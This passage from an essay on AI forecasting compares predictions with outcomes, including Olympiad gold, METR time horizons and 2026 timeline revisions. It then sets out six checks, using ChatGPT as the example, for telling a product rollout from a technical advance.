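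Forecasters underestimated progress on the Mathematical Olympiad by even more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. AI specialists gave it 8.6%. In the exchange described earlier, Christiano estimated about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

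This result modestly favours Yudkowsky. Someone who had considered the two men equally likely to be right should now put the odds at about two to one in his favour. The result can't have come from a rollout, because the public couldn't use either of the winning systems at the time. It was a technical advance, and most of the forecasters had been extrapolating from models that could barely do mathematics.

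Forecasters can also expect too much. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, especially in programming. He reviewed progress through August in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Very fast progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours, but GPT-5 had reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. He later clarified in a Redwood Research comment that GPT-5 itself wasn't the main reason for the change.

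In his review, Greenblatt distinguishes a level shift from an acceleration. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, but he thought the faster pace could reflect a one-off rise when o3 came out. He expected doublings to take about 170 days over the next two years.

That correction seems to have gone too far. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to 290 minutes by February 2026, but METR estimated Opus 4.6's at 719 minutes. Part of the difference comes from METR's change of tasks. After allowing for that, Opus 4.6 was still four or five months ahead of Greenblatt's revised forecast, rather than seven, though the margin of error on such long horizons is wide. Its horizon also passed eight hours only six months later than in his very fast scenario.

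The choice of dates matters here too. Greenblatt used public release dates, so he counted o3 as a 2025 model, although OpenAI had demonstrated a version of it in December 2024. Between o3's release in April and GPT-5's in August, the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 204 days. Counting from the December demonstration gives one every 415 days, which would suggest that progress had nearly stalled. But a fair comparison needs the same kind of date for both models, and this one uses o3's demonstration date and GPT-5's release date.

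In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made a large revision in the other direction. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. The post puts AI's own contribution at a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

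All the forecasters involved now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

A forecaster whose model gave an event less than 4% is right to reconsider the model, but much of the new forecast comes from one document, and outsiders can't see most of its evidence. If AI accounts for 80% of the overall speed-up, which METR estimates at a factor of 1.3 to 3, then AI's contribution is a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. If AI accounted for only half of a twofold speed-up, its contribution would be a factor of 1.4.

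Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. The methods rely heavily on the same recent data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When the group required their main model to match the speed-up of 1.7, its median date was February 2027. When they also required it to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

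The revision was sudden partly because of when the information came out. Anthropic's models changed much less between August and November than the forecasts did.

### Six checks, with ChatGPT as the example

A forecaster can't wait years to find out whether an event was a rollout, but some checks are possible within weeks.

A forecaster can start by dating the capability from when it first existed, using the same kind of date for every model. ChatGPT's base model and InstructGPT both date from early 2022, so most of what amazed people that December was about ten months old.

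Next, run older models on the same tasks, with equal tools and an equal budget. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, did this for six OpenAI models on 21 sets of language tasks. They found that gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT's model for developers, was about as good as its predecessor text-davinci-003 on most tasks and worse on three kinds. That predecessor was itself no better on most tasks than text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2022. On one test, the models had to judge the opinions in laptop reviews:

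| Model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (the base of the GPT-3.5 series) | 93% | 97% |
| text-davinci-002 | 86% | 85% |
| text-davinci-003 | 84% | 86% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 86% | 91% |

The base model did best, which suggests that training a model to be pleasant to talk to can slightly reduce its performance on some tests. The comparison isn't exact, since Ye and colleagues gave the base model only 100 questions per test but gave gpt-3.5-turbo every question.

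The third check is to use graded scores, because a pass-or-fail test can miss an ability the model already has. Ye and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 often gave no usable answer to a question unless the prompt ended with a word such as "Answer". Without that word, it would often have failed a pass-or-fail test of a task it could do. Graded evidence on helpfulness came at the start of 2022, when human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. This was a measurable jump in usability, but it came well before ChatGPT.

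Forecasters should also choose the form of the trend before they see the new result. Otherwise they can too easily pick a curve that makes the result look ordinary or extraordinary. For ChatGPT, the choice hardly matters, because GPT-3.5, the model behind it, didn't set a record on MMLU and so couldn't break the trend in records. It scored 70% by OpenAI's later figures, and Google had already reported 75% in October 2022.

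Fifth, a forecaster can check whether independent measures agree. Ye and colleagues' tests, the MMLU scores and the statements of ChatGPT's makers all do. But the tests mostly used short questions with definite answers, and none measured how well a model keeps up a conversation, which is where Fedus thought the new data had helped most. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals for this reason, though this helps little if the signals all miss the same thing.

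Finally, a forecaster can check whether users, prices or spending changed at the same moment. They changed a lot when ChatGPT launched, although the model behind it had changed little. Documents seen by Kahn projected that OpenAI's revenue would grow from about $30 million in 2022 to $200 million in 2023 and more than $1 billion in 2024.

Nearly all the evidence here suggests that ChatGPT was a rollout with a real but modest improvement in usability. GPT-4, which came out 104 days later, was very different. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5, and that gain didn't depend on how many people had heard of the model. A forecaster who correctly identified ChatGPT as a rollout but concluded that the technology wasn't improving would have been wrong within four months.

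### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI was already testing GPT-4 privately when ChatGPT launched. Even a perfect analysis of ChatGPT would have revealed nothing about the stronger model, and this is the most serious limit on the procedure. The public also had no access to the Olympiad system of 2025, Mythos Preview before April 2026, or the models behind the mathematical results of that autumn.

Developers often keep the inputs of released models secret too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety.

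Comparisons between models become harder to rerun with time. OpenAI has withdrawn the text-davinci models, so nobody outside the company can repeat Ye and colleagues' comparison with new tests. Researchers who want to measure a jump need to save each model's answers while it is still available, or use models with downloadable weights.

Companies could help forecasters date advances by when they happened, without revealing their secrets. Wiblin notes that Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of software flaws that Mythos Preview had found but nobody had yet fixed. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but anyone who later sees the document can confirm that it matches. Developers could publish hashes of their internal test results and release the results a year later. This would prove that a company had a result by a certain date, but it wouldn't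 reveal how many attempts had failed or which results the company had chosen not to record.
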